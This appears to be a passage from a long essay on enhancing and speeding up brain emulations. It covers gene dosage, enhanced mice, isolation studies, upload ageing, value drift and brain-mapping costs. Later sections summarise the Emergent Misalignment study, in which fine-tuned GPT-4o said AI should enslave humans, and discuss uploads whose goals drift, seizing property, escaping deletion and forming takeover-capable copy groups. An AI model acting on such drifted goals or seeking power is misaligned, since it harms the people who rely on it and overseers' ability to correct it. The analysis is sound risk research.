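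Most genes are less sensitive than this one. Ryan Collins and colleagues, in *A cross-disorder dosage sensitivity map of the human genome* (2022), used data from nearly a million people to estimate which genes cause harm when someone has one copy too few or too many. Of about 18,600 genes outside the sex chromosomes, they classed 2,987 as sensitive to a missing copy and 1,559 as sensitive to an extra one. Roughly eleven genes in twelve could therefore have an extra copy without causing obvious disease.

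But even if only a small share of genes are sensitive, the risk of changing one grows with each gene a project alters. If a project doubled 20 genes chosen at random, it would have only about an 18 percent chance of avoiding all the sensitive ones. A map like this one would let it choose genes that are less likely to be sensitive. However, the map can't rule out harms too mild to send anyone to a doctor, such as a slight loss of concentration.

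### What Williams syndrome shows

Yudkowsky followed Deacon in blaming Williams syndrome on frontal lobes that are too large for the rest of the cortex. Later research contradicts most of this account.

Children with Williams syndrome usually start talking late. Jon Brock's *Language abilities in Williams syndrome* (2007), a review of the evidence, found that their grammar is generally no better than their overall mental age would predict. Their language seems exceptional mainly in comparison with their very poor spatial skills. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay similarly noted at the time that people with the syndrome make characteristic grammatical errors.

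In Williams syndrome, the frontal lobes also seem to have too little influence on social behaviour. Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues (2005), in *Neural correlates of genetically abnormal social cognition in Williams syndrome*, scanned people with the syndrome while they looked at threatening pictures. The amygdala, which helps detect danger, responded unusually weakly to threatening faces and unusually strongly to threatening scenes. The part of the frontal lobe that normally regulates the amygdala did not respond as it does in other people. These findings fit a child with the syndrome who runs up to strangers but is terrified of heights or thunder.

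The cause may have little to do with the size of brain regions. People with Williams syndrome lack one copy of about 25 genes. Barak and colleagues (2019) deleted one of these, *Gtf2i*, from certain neurons in the front of the mouse brain. The mice became unusually sociable, and their nerve fibres had too little insulation. A drug that helps restore the insulation made their social behaviour more normal.

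An extra copy of the same stretch of DNA has nearly the opposite effect. Mervis and colleagues (2012) found separation anxiety in about 30 percent of children with the extra copy, but in only about 4 percent of children with Williams syndrome. So the syndrome is good evidence that brains are sensitive to gene dosage, but not that they fail when one region outgrows another. It also supports Yudkowsky's worry about value drift, since a change in the dose of one gene can alter how much an animal wants company.

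### Mice that learn faster

Biologists have also tried to improve brains. Tang and colleagues (1999), in *Genetic enhancement of learning and memory in mice*, gave mice extra NR2B, a component of the NMDA receptor, which ketamine blocks. The receptor lets a synapse grow stronger when the neurons on both sides are active at about the same time. NR2B keeps the receptor's channel open longer, and young animals have more NR2B than adults, which may be one reason they learn so readily.

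The altered mice could still recognise an object after three days, when normal mice had mostly forgotten it, but after a week both groups had forgotten it. The altered mice also found a hidden platform in a pool of water sooner, and they learned faster that a place was dangerous and, later, that it had become safe again.

Wei and colleagues (2001) then tested how such mice respond to pain. The mice reacted normally to brief pain but stayed sensitive for longer than other mice after an injection that caused inflammation. Bostrom and colleagues used these "Doogie" mice as an example of a hidden drawback. Tang's team replied that the mice might just be better at learning from pain. If so, the change that improved their memory also made an injury harder to forget, and engineers would find it difficult to keep one effect without the other.

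By 2009, scientists had made about 30 strains of mice that, like the NR2B mice, did better than normal on tests of learning or memory. These strains are strong evidence against the view that nearly any change to a brain makes it worse. But laboratory mice have plenty of food and no predators, so drawbacks that matter in the wild may not show. The tests also measure simple memory rather than reasoning.

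Most of these strains have a single change, but the fragility argument depends most on what happens when changes accumulate. Biologists could test this by crossing the strains one after another and checking whether the tenth improvement helps as much as the first. If the animals began having seizures after the third or fourth cross, that would be the first direct support for Yudkowsky's fourth premise.

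### Mice and marmosets with more cortex

Only humans have the gene *ARHGAP11B*, which makes the cells that produce neurons divide more often before birth. In mouse embryos, it increased the number of these cells, and in some cases the normally smooth cortex began to fold. Xing and colleagues (2021), in *Expression of human-specific ARHGAP11B in mice leads to neocortex expansion and increased memory flexibility*, found that mice with the gene still had a larger cortex with more neurons as adults. They were also less anxious than normal mice and better at adjusting when a reward moved to a new place.

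Heide and colleagues (2020) gave the gene to marmosets, which are small monkeys. The fetuses' cortex grew larger and developed folds that marmosets don't usually have. The team ended the pregnancies at about 100 days, some 50 days before they were due, because they thought it would be unethical to let the animals be born without knowing how the gene might affect their behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that one gene can enlarge a monkey's cortex, but not whether the monkey would be smarter or even healthy.

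In 2025, Liu and colleagues reported that mice with the human version of HARE5, a genetic switch that controls when another gene is active, also grew a larger cortex with more neurons. A developing brain seems able to absorb extra neurons and still function. But all these changes began in the embryo, before the neurons had formed most of their connections, so none of the experiments shows what would happen if someone added neurons to an adult brain.

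### What human variation shows

If raising intelligence within the human range made brains unstable, the most intelligent people should have more mental illness. Camille Williams and colleagues tested this in *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders* (2023), using a large British health database. People who scored at least two standard deviations above the mean on intelligence tests had no more mental illness than people with average scores. They had less anxiety and post-traumatic stress, but were more likely to have allergies. People who volunteer for such databases tend to be healthier than average, so the study may miss some people who became seriously ill.

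Geneticists can look for trade-offs more directly with a genetic correlation, which measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how far the same genetic variants influence two traits. Savage and colleagues (2018) studied the variants linked to intelligence in 269,867 people and found genetic correlations of about −0.2 with schizophrenia, −0.3 with Alzheimer's disease and −0.4 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The negative correlations mean that variants that raise intelligence tend to lower the risk of these disorders.

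The correlation with autism was positive, at about 0.25, which could indicate a trade-off. But the correlation is weak and concerns common variants, whereas many of the rare mutations that cause autism lower intelligence. A programme that selected for intelligence could also select against autism risk, because most of the relevant variants affect one much more than the other.

Success in research takes more than intelligence. Demange and colleagues (2021) separated the genetic influences on education that act through measured cognitive ability from those that don't, such as influences on persistence and curiosity. The non-cognitive influences were associated with a higher risk of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. The personality of a productive scientist may therefore carry psychiatric risks that intelligence alone does not.

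People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave et al., 2019) found a correlation of 0.19 among about 13,600 people. That correlation predicts that someone with a brain two standard deviations (roughly 20 percent) larger than average would score about six IQ points higher. Differences in size must therefore matter much less than differences in how brains are organised. Men's brains are more than 10 percent larger than women's on average, yet the two sexes have nearly the same average intelligence.

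### Beyond the human range

Embryo selection stays mostly within the range that these studies cover. An intelligence explosion would quickly go beyond it, and a harm too small to notice within that range could become overwhelming outside it.

Suppose that every standard deviation of some change to the brain adds 3 IQ points, but that the brain also works less well the further it gets from normal. Let the cost be a quarter of a point multiplied by the square of the distance:

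net gain = 3d − 0.25d²

Here *d* is the number of standard deviations from the average.

| Distance from average | Benefit | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 points | 0.25 points | 2.75 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 1 point | 5 points |
| 6 | 18 points | 9 points | 9 points |
| 10 | 30 points | 25 points | 5 points |
| 12 | 36 points | 36 points | none |
| 15 | 45 points | 56 points | a loss of 11 points |

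Almost everyone is within two standard deviations of the average, where the cost is at most one point. Researchers would need a lot of data to distinguish this curve from a straight line. If they assumed a straight line, they would predict a gain of 45 points at 15 standard deviations, when the real result would be a loss.

The numbers are invented, and the real curve might bend much less. Advocates of genetic enhancement point out that chicken breeders kept making progress for 40 standard deviations. But those birds are prone to lameness and heart failure, because their muscles have outgrown the rest of the body. Breeders accept this since the chickens live for only a few weeks. A mind meant to do research for centuries of its own experience would need to be much healthier.

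Every generation of chickens also had to hatch, grow and reproduce, so selection removed the combinations that didn't work. An upload project that made one large change, such as doubling a region of the cortex, would have no comparable process to remove failures.

### A larger brain in a computer

Adding neurons is the simplest proposal for making an upload smarter, and evolution hasn't added more of them to animals because larger brains also have disadvantages. Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bred guppies for larger brains. After two generations, the large-brained line had brains about 9 percent bigger than those of the small-brained line, and its females did better on a test of telling two symbols from four. But the large-brained fish also had smaller guts and produced 19 percent fewer young in their first brood. An upload would get the benefit without either disadvantage because it doesn't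 digest food or bear young.

The following table compares the main limits on brain size in a body and in a computer.

| Limit | In a body | In a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | the head must fit through the mother's pelvis | disappears |
| Energy | more neurons need more food | becomes a cost in hardware and electricity |
| Wiring | long-distance fibres fill a growing share of the brain | simulated fibres take up no space, but connections still use memory |
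| Signal delay | signals take longer to cross a larger brain | engineers can choose the delay, up to a point |
| Balance between regions | each region must suit the others | remains |
| Learning | new neurons need years of experience | remains, but takes less calendar time |

Wiring is a serious limit on the size of a biological brain. Zhang and Sejnowski (2000) compared mammals of very different sizes and found that when the volume of grey matter doubles, the long-distance fibres connecting it take up about 2.3 times as much space. An emulation avoids this limit because its fibres are just entries in a list of connections.

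Signal delay limits an upload only when it runs very fast. If an upload runs a thousand times faster than a human, a signal that takes 30 milliseconds to cross a biological brain must cross the computer in 30 microseconds. Light travels nine kilometres in that time, so the upload could run across a whole data centre. At a million times human speed, the signal has only 30 nanoseconds, in which light travels nine metres, so the computer would have to fit inside a small room. Enlarging the upload's brain would make this harder, so a project might have to choose between a larger mind and a faster one.

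Of the limits on changing a brain, the need for balance between regions is the one that running the brain on a computer does least to remove. A brain's total number of neurons means little by itself. An elephant has about 257 billion, three times as many as a human, but 98 percent of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Its cortex has only about 5.6 billion, compared with 16 billion in ours. Hemimegalencephaly, a condition in which one hemisphere outgrows the other and causes seizures, is a more worrying example. But the overgrown tissue is also malformed, so size may not be the main problem.

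Evolution provides some guidance about proportions. Finlay and Darlington (1995), in *Linked regularities in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, compared 131 species and found that the size of the whole brain predicts the size of most regions quite accurately. The cortex grows fastest, so it makes up a larger share of a larger brain. Engineers who wanted to double an upload's brain could extend these trends beyond the human size instead of enlarging every region equally, as Hanson suggested, or only the frontal cortex, as Yudkowsky feared.

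Biologists disagree about whether the human frontal cortex is larger than primate scaling predicts. Barton and Venditti (2013) concluded that our frontal lobes are about as large as expected for a primate with our brain size. Donahue and colleagues (2018) found that the prefrontal cortex, the part most involved in planning, takes up a larger share of the cortex in humans than in chimpanzees or macaques. If Barton and Venditti are right, evolution produced the human brain largely by enlarging an ape brain, which would be a good sign for enlarging it further.

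These curves describe how large each region should be, but not how billions of new neurons should connect to an adult's existing ones. In a growing brain, development and experience form those connections. Development is also when children adapt best to losing a hemisphere, and when extra cortex did mice no obvious harm. The safest way to get a larger emulated brain would probably be to let one grow up from infancy, but that would produce a new person instead of improving the engineer the project had copied.

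## Would a fast or improved upload stay sane and keep its goals?

At a thousand times human speed, an upload would live through a year of experience in less than nine hours. That sounds like a strain, but speed alone can't drive an upload mad. Let *x* be the complete state of a brain model, including every voltage, synaptic strength and chemical level, and let *u* be the input from its senses. The model's rules determine how quickly the state changes:

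dx/dt = F(x, u(t))

Now suppose engineers make every process *k* times faster and deliver the inputs *k* times faster too. The state of the fast model, *y*, follows this equation:

dy/dt = k·F(y, u(kt))

If both models start in the same state, the solution is y(t) = x(kt), because the chain rule gives x(kt) a rate of change of k·F(x(kt), u(kt)). The fast model therefore passes through the same states in the same order. If the slow model would stay sane through a year of certain experiences, the fast model will stay sane through the same experiences. If the model includes random noise, both versions have the same chance of going mad.

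A digital emulation meets the first condition almost automatically. The program runs in small steps, and a faster computer finishes each one sooner without changing the result. But engineers have to speed up everything. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Reexamining the neurobiological correlates of subjective experience for whole-brain emulation (slides)* (2025), from a workshop talk, stresses that processes that may shape experience take anywhere from milliseconds to years. Suppose a stress hormone normally clears from the blood in an hour. If a separate program simulated the body at ordinary speed, an upload running a thousand times faster would stay frightened for about six weeks of its own time.

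### A world that hardly moves

The second condition is harder to meet because the outside world doesn't speed up. The table below shows how long some ordinary events would seem to last to a fast upload.

| Outside event | At 100 times human speed | At 1,000 times | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second of speech | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| A five-minute phone call | 8 hours | 3.5 days | 9.5 years |
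| A night of eight hours | 33 days | 11 months | 900 years |
| A one-week experiment | 2 years | 19 years | 19,000 years |
| A year | 100 years | 1,000 years | 1,000,000 years |

An upload running at a thousand times human speed couldn't follow human speech unless software recorded it and played it back faster. Controlling a robot would also be awkward, because an arm movement that takes half a second would seem to the upload to take about eight minutes. Hanson suggests giving such an upload a robot body about a millimetre tall, which could move quickly enough to match its thoughts.

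The upload could also slow down when it needed to talk to someone. In a ten-minute conversation at human speed, it would lose a week of work and fall a week behind its colleagues. It could instead send a copy running at human speed. This would need only a thousandth of the computing, although AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* points out that slowing down saves little once storing the brain costs more than running it. The copy would have to report back in words, because nobody would know how to merge its memories with the original's.

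Uploads running at the same speed could talk to each other normally in a virtual world. Hanson calculates that at a thousand times human speed, their computers could be up to 15 kilometres apart before delays disrupted a meeting. A fast upload therefore needn't be alone, but it would be largely cut off from everyone who wasn't an upload.

### What isolation does to people

Four volunteers left a sealed habitat in Houston on 31 October 2026 after living as if on Mars for 378 days. Messages took up to 22 minutes each way, according to NASA's *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars*, so the crew could wait 44 minutes for a reply. An upload running at a thousand times human speed would experience the same wait if a human colleague replied in 2.6 seconds. The crew also went two weeks with no outside contact, as Texas Public Radio's *They spent more than a year inside a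 NASA hangar in Houston* (2026) reports. The upload would experience a silence that long whenever its human colleagues left for 20 minutes.

Ellen Ellis, the crew's medical officer, said that on most days she didn't feel isolated, because she had three teammates to rely on. People tend to speak well of a mission on the day it ends, but a longer experiment also found that some people cope well. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) reports on the six men of Mars-500, who spent 17 months in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. Two showed no disturbance and reported no distress. One reported symptoms of depression in 93 percent of the weeks, reaching mild-to-moderate levels in more than a tenth of them. Persistent insomnia left one man tired and often slow to react.

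The men reported five times as many conflicts with mission control as with each other. Fast uploads might have the same trouble with human managers, since a manager who took an hour to answer a question would keep them waiting for six weeks.

*Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*, a paper on a similar Chinese experiment, reports that all six men in Mars-500 finished without major health problems, and that an earlier 105-day trial had no measurable effect on stress or sleep. In the full Mars-500 mission, average depression scores roughly doubled in the second half, though they stayed very low, at about 3 on a scale of 100. Some effects may therefore take longer than 105 days to appear.

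Mars-500 kept six men together for 520 days, which is only eight and a half person-years. If people in these conditions had one serious breakdown every three years on average, there would still be about a 6 percent chance of seeing none. So Mars-500 is good evidence that healthy, carefully chosen people can stay sane in a small group for a year or two, but almost no evidence about whether they could stay sane for a century.

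Relationships within a group can also deteriorate. *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* describes a team that spent ten months at an Antarctic station wearing sensors that recorded who was near whom. The team split into subgroups, and its members grew more suspicious of each other even though they lived close together.

Being alone seems to be much worse. *Shedding Light on “the Hole”* (Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2020) combined studies of prisoners kept in solitary confinement, usually for 22 to 24 hours a day. Their psychological symptoms were 0.45 standard deviations worse than other prisoners', so if scores follow a bell curve, the average prisoner in solitary had worse symptoms than about two-thirds of the others. In one large study, people who had been in solitary were 1.78 times as likely as other former prisoners to die by suicide within a year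 of release. The studies varied in quality, and prisons don't choose people for solitary at random, so isolation may not explain the whole difference. In one study that followed prisoners for two months, those in solitary improved.

A slightly faulty upload might find isolation harder to bear. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* cites a study in which prisoners with mental disorders were 1.16 standard deviations more distressed in confinement than prisoners without them. They would probably have been more distressed anywhere, though, so the difference doesn't show how much harm the confinement did.

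A lone upload would have comforts that prisoners lack, such as interesting work, books and a pleasant virtual house, but it would still be safer to give it company. If the hardware required rises in proportion to speed, ten uploads at a hundred times human speed need the same amount as one at a thousand times, so a project with limited hardware could trade speed for companionship. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams together, and team members to spend most of their free time with each other. He also expects people to avoid having two copies of the same person in one social group, since the copies would know all the same stories.

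Because uploads are fast, a project could test teams before relying on them. At a thousand times human speed, a repeat of Mars-500 would take about twelve and a half hours. Running it with a hundred teams of six would cost roughly $170 million, if an upload costs $200,000 a year at human speed. The project could then copy the team that got on best. A hundred-year trial would take five weeks, and would be the only direct way to find out how a century in a virtual office affects people.

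### Old minds and fresh starts

Hanson thinks that within a few centuries of experience, even contented uploads would become too inflexible to compete with younger ones. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he put a useful career at perhaps one century. He hypothesizes that as a system adapts to one situation, it becomes more fragile and harder to adapt to another. He thinks this happens to animal brains, software and product designs as well as to people.

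In *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?* (2015), the computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagrees with Hanson. He argues that much of human mental ageing is physical damage, such as lost neurons, inflammation and falling hormone levels, which software doesn't have to suffer. He also argues that updates can make software more flexible. Linux began as an operating system for one kind of personal computer, and after more than 14,000 programmers had worked on it, it ran much of the internet. Lemire says that if Hanson were right, heavily updated programs should age faster than neglected ones, but he believes they age more slowly.

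Hanson replied in *Why Does Software Rot?* by distinguishing a system's architecture from its content, which people can add or change without disturbing the rest. Linux could grow so large because its architecture suited a stable problem, but every addition made that architecture harder to change. When a new problem needs a different architecture, programmers usually have to start again.

On this view, an old upload could keep learning new facts but would struggle with an idea that required it to rethink everything else it knew. This would do little harm to an accountant but would be a serious handicap in research, where the most valuable ideas sometimes require that kind of rethinking.

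Human ageing probably makes the problem look worse than it would be for uploads. Ageing causes physical damage, but Lemire points out that older people also have less reason to learn a new field when they can already make a living from what they know. A 90-year-old upload with two more centuries of work ahead would have more reason to learn one.

Errors in the emulation could cause a different kind of ageing. If the model's learning rule made certain synapses 0.1 percent stronger each year and nothing corrected them, they would be 5 percent too strong after 50 years, which a brain might tolerate. They would be 22 percent too strong after 200 years, and nearly three times as strong as they should be after a thousand. Evolution has not selected against such slow errors in biological brains, because nobody lives long enough to suffer from them.

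Restarting from a younger copy gets rid of both kinds of ageing. Hanson thinks uploads could afford to save a copy of themselves at least once every five minutes of experience, so there would be plenty of younger versions to choose from. But each new copy would have to use notes to catch up on what the later version had learned.

Suppose each career lasts a century and studying a century's work takes five years. The second copy would spend only 5 percent of its career catching up. If study time grew in proportion to the record, the eleventh copy would spend 50 years on it, and the twenty-first would have no time left for research. At a thousand times human speed, the project would reach that point in about two years.

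Human science has the same problem and partly solves it with textbooks, which turn decades of work into a few weeks of reading. Uploads could also write textbooks, and they could overlap their careers so that older copies taught younger ones. Hanson also expects old uploads to retire to slow speeds, which takes very little computing power. A project could keep its retired experts at human speed and briefly speed one up when somebody needed advice.

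### Coming to want something else

Restarting an upload also undoes any change in its goals, which may matter more to the outside world than whether it can still learn. Even a small risk of such a change would add up quickly in a fast upload. An upload with a one in a thousand chance of developing a dangerous aim in each year of experience would have a 63 percent chance of doing so within a thousand of those years, which would pass in one calendar year at a thousand times human speed. In a debate with Hanson on Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan similarly calculated that if each generation of uploads had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing biological people's property, the chance per calendar year would be around 40 percent. Hanson answered that he had never meant to offer that much reassurance.

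Altering uploads to make them smarter adds another source of value drift. When a project selects copies for their research scores, as in the breeding scheme described earlier, it may also change their motives without meaning to. An alteration might raise scores by making an upload more competitive, or less troubled by other people's objections. Animal breeders see such side effects often and can estimate them:

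shift in the second trait = ρ × gain in the selected trait

Both changes are in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between the two traits across the inherited differences that breeders select from. If the correlation between research ability and ruthlessness among altered uploads were 0.2, a project that raised ability by five standard deviations would raise ruthlessness by one.

Other alterations would shift motives at random. Many of these shifts would cancel out, so random shifts of 0.05 standard deviations per round would typically add up to only about 0.5 after 100 rounds and 1.3 after 650. A steady push of just 0.01 per round would add up to 1 and 6.5 over the same periods. As with errors in copying a brain, small changes are most dangerous when they all point the same way, and selection tends to produce changes of this kind.

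These correlations are invented, but animals show side effects like these. The mice that grew a larger cortex after scientists gave them a human gene were also less anxious than other mice. A less anxious researcher might get more done but also take more risks with dangerous experiments.

An upload might see nothing wrong with changes to its own values. An uploaded scientist might care about both her work and her children, and each alteration might make the work a little more absorbing. By the fortieth alteration, she would rarely think of her children and would remember her earlier self as easily distracted. If asked whether she wanted to go back, she would refuse, because she would judge the question by her current values. Every version might have approved of the next. If each kept 99 percent of the previous version's commitments, the hundredth would keep only 37 percent of the original's.

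A project could compare each new version with the original instead of with the one just before it. It could wake a saved copy of the scientist and ask what she thinks of her successor. It could also run a test that is impossible with a biological person, by giving an unaltered copy the same experiences and arguments that the altered one had. If the unaltered copy came to the same new opinions, those experiences and arguments probably caused them; otherwise, the alteration is a likelier cause.

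The test gets less useful as the gap in intelligence grows. A much smarter version might hold a new opinion for a good reason that the original couldn't follow, so disagreement would no longer prove that anything had gone wrong. Agreement would also prove little, since the smarter version might be able to talk the original into almost anything.

Another proposal is to leave a long time between rounds. Each improved mind could then study how the last alteration worked and look for a way to make the next one without disturbing its motives. At a thousand times human speed, 50 years of study would take 18 days, so a project could fit 20 such generations into a year. Long generations reduce careless alterations, but decades of ordinary experience can also change each mind's values. A project could reduce that problem by having the old mind write down its findings, then altering a younger copy.

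The project could also stop after a few rounds, while the uploads' motives were still close to the original ones. The smarter uploads could then work on designing an AI with well-understood goals, if that looked safer. But stopping early and going slowly both work only if everyone with the technology does the same, so some people would prefer uploading to begin as a monopoly or under strict regulation.

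### Evidence from trained networks

Experiments on artificial neural networks give some idea of how far a narrow change can spread. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training examples included a statement that the code was for a security class. Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced similar changes by training models on bad medical advice, and researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse the damage. However, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that efforts to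 shape the character of its Claude models often change their behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These findings suggest that the size of a change is a poor guide to how much it will alter a mind's character. It is unclear whether this applies to uploads. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of people from its training text, so a narrow change may switch it from one to another. A brain has a single character formed over decades, and drives such as fear and affection that don't come from reading. Those drives might keep an upload's motives steady while engineers altered other parts of its brain. But if their changes reached the drives, they could affect everything the upload wanted.

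### When copies compete

Even if one project kept its uploads' values steady, competition could favour uploads with different values, such as the self-sacrificing groups of copies mentioned earlier. Shulman calls these groups superorganisms, by analogy with ant colonies.

Shulman starts from Hanson's prediction that copying would drive wages down to the cost of hardware. Workers with even a small advantage could then pay more for computing time, and those without it could no longer afford to run. Self-sacrificing groups would have several such advantages. Shulman thinks that restarting a rested copy for each short task might multiply their output severalfold. (Hanson estimates a saving of two or three times.) They could also try thousands of teaching methods or brain alterations on their own members, keep the best result and delete the rest. Uploads who cared about their own survival would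 refuse or try to escape.

The larger their advantage, the faster such groups would take over. If they began as 1 percent of all uploads and the ratio of their numbers to everyone else's grew by 10 percent a month, they would become a majority in about four years. If that ratio doubled every month, it would take about seven months. Hanson expects the upload era to last only a year or two, so groups with a small advantage might not become a majority before it ends.

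Shulman doesn't think it would be hard to find people willing to join. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Somebody with that view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept it as soldiers accept the risk of death. Even an upload that cared only about its own future copies would have a reason to train them to care about each other. None of this shows how a copy would feel ten minutes before its own deletion, and a person who accepted that view of survival in a survey may feel differently then.

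Governments could forbid such groups, but Shulman expects that countries that allowed them would grow faster and become stronger. He also imagines a war in which a country could destroy its rival but would lose 90 percent of its own population. Ordinary people would find that unbearable, but a superorganism might think it worthwhile because it could replace its losses with new copies.

Groups of copied uploads could be very good at preventing experience from changing their members' values. A group could test one saved copy thoroughly for loyalty, run millions of duplicates briefly, and replace them before their opinions changed. But a group that never altered the saved copy would fall behind rivals that altered theirs. Shulman warns that when a small gain in productivity decides who survives, competition could force every group to adopt alterations that raise output but risk madness or changed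 values. After many rounds of this, the population could have nothing left that earlier people would value.

Shulman suggests that superorganisms might also stop this competition. Two groups that distrusted each other could form joint inspection teams from copies of both to check that neither was running forbidden experiments. Regularly resetting the inspectors to an earlier saved state would erase any secrets they had learned. Enough such agreements could create a single authority over all uploads. It might enforce a liberal constitution, or become a tyranny that never ended because its police would never change their minds. Shulman therefore thinks it may be best to choose and test the first uploads very carefully, so that any groups that grow from them start with decent values.

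## Would emulation arrive in time to matter?

Choosing the first uploads carefully will do little good if AI has already done the research they were meant to do. Hanson expected uploads to come before human-level AI, and Shulman's scenario depended on that order. AI is now far ahead, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain.

### What it would cost to map a brain

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, estimated what it would take to map the connections among a mouse's 70 million neurons. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, 20 electron microscopes would have to run for about five years, at a cost of $200 million to $300 million. Software would trace the neurons, and having people correct its mistakes would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The whole project could take 17 years.

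Correcting the mistakes, or proofreading, is by far the largest job. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimated that it would take about 100,000 person-years for a mouse brain, or nearly three hours per neuron. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops mapping methods, attributes more than 95 percent of the total cost to proofreading. Wellcome still recommended a complete map of the mouse brain as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years.

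The January 2026 Asimov Press article describes a path that would take about five years and $100 million. It depends on three recent advances. The first is expansion microscopy, in which technicians soak brain tissue in a polymer that swells, stretching the tissue to about 20 times its normal width. A nerve fibre 50 nanometres wide becomes a micrometre wide, so an ordinary light microscope can see it. The second is E11 Bio's set of protein barcodes, which coloured antibodies make visible, so that each neuron shows up in its own colour. If a traced branch changes colour partway along, the software has probably joined two different cells. The third is PATHFINDER, a Google program that traces neurons and can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour.

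At that rate, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would still take about 7.4 million hours. If a person has to supervise every hour, that is about 3,700 working years. Wellcome's figures imply at least $70,000 per person-year, so proofreading alone would cost $260 million or more. The $100 million estimate is therefore believable only if the colours, or better software, remove most of the remaining work.

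Marblestone and Payne are even more optimistic in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They think mapping a mouse brain could soon cost about $30 million, and they ask the American government for $150 million to map the brains of five small mammals in five years. Payne runs E11 Bio and Marblestone co-founded the organisation that launched it, so they have a stake in the answer. But they are probably right that later brains would cost less to map than the first, since the same microscopes and robots can process them all.

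Eon Systems has the most ambitious schedule. In March 2026 it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Asimov Press allows more time than that just to map the brain, and researchers had mapped only 0.2 percent of a mouse brain by September 2025.

A human brain is about 2,400 times larger than a mouse's. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 analysis written with the help of an AI model, estimates that scanning a human brain with today's electron microscopes would cost around $100 billion. Expansion microscopy with faster light microscopes might reduce this to about $4 billion, but would need some 16,000 microscopes running for a year. These rough figures don't include the cost of learning how neurons change over time. Researchers would also want to finish at least one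 mouse first. Scanning destroys the brain, so if engineers later found they had missed an important molecule, they couldn't scan the same brain again.

Asimov Press expects the first human brain emulation within the next few decades, and not within the next few years.

### Eighty-six billion simple neurons

The largest simulation of a human brain so far comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics processors, the kind of chip that also runs most AI. Each second of brain activity took 65 to 119 seconds to compute, depending on how often the neurons fired. At the slowest speed, about 1/120 of real time, simulating an eight-hour working day would take about 40 days.

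The team had to guess most of the wiring. They started with MRI scans of one team member's brain, which show roughly how strongly regions connect but not which way the signals travel. They assumed every long-distance connection is excitatory. They gave each neuron an average of about 560 synapses, while a real neuron can have up to 10,000. They left out the delays between neurons, about a dozen important kinds of receptor and channel, and all plasticity.

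The team set the synapse strengths by adjusting the model until its activity matched the brain scans. The match was close for a brain at rest, with a correlation of 0.93. But they had fitted a smaller model of 200 million neurons, and scaling it up hardly changed the signals. A model with a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons can evidently match a brain scan this well, so the match is poor evidence that any individual neuron behaves correctly.

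They also tried a task in which a team member rated how pleasant some pictures were. The model had no visual input, so the team fed it activity estimated from scans of the person's visual cortex. The average correlation with the real scans fell to 0.53. Ratings predicted from the model's activity had a correlation of 0.58 with the real ones, which is surprisingly good for such crude wiring. Still, like the Japanese simulation of 68 billion neurons, it was mainly a test of the computers. It contains none of the person's memories, because an MRI scan doesn't show the synapses that store them.

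### Too slow and too expensive

An upload would need far more computing than the Fudan model because it would have to track each synapse in more detail. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one upload running at human speed would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mostly to hold its synapses in memory. At $2 an hour per chip, the upload would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year.

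The examples in earlier sections assumed $200,000 a year. If the cost of computing halved every two years, the price would take nearly 22 years to fall from the first figure to the second. Engineers might get there sooner by finding shortcuts in the model, as Shulman expected, but they could only start looking once they had a working upload to test.

Speed would be an even bigger problem. The model has to advance in steps of about a tenth of a millisecond, and the chips have to exchange their results after each one. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds per step, and the calculation alone takes about 11. At ten times human speed, they have only 10 microseconds, too little for 20,000 chips to finish even the calculation. Spreading the work over more chips would help, at a higher cost per upload, but beyond a hundred times human speed each step would be over before one chip could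 send a message to another and get a reply. No amount of money would get an upload much past that speed on hardware like this, whereas Hanson assumed that one could run up to a million times faster if its owner paid in proportion. Hardware designed for the job might do much better, but nobody is likely to design it until there is an upload to run on it.

AI agents already have most of the advantages that Shulman expected from uploads. Companies can copy these agents at will and run them faster than people work. The agents already do a growing share of AI research, so uploads won't be the first fast digital researchers. By the same 2026 estimate, the 20,000 chips that one upload needs could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

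Shulman's reasoning still holds, because his growth equation applies equally to any researchers that run as software and can make themselves cheaper to run. But if such growth leads to an intelligence explosion, AI will probably start it before anyone scans a human brain.

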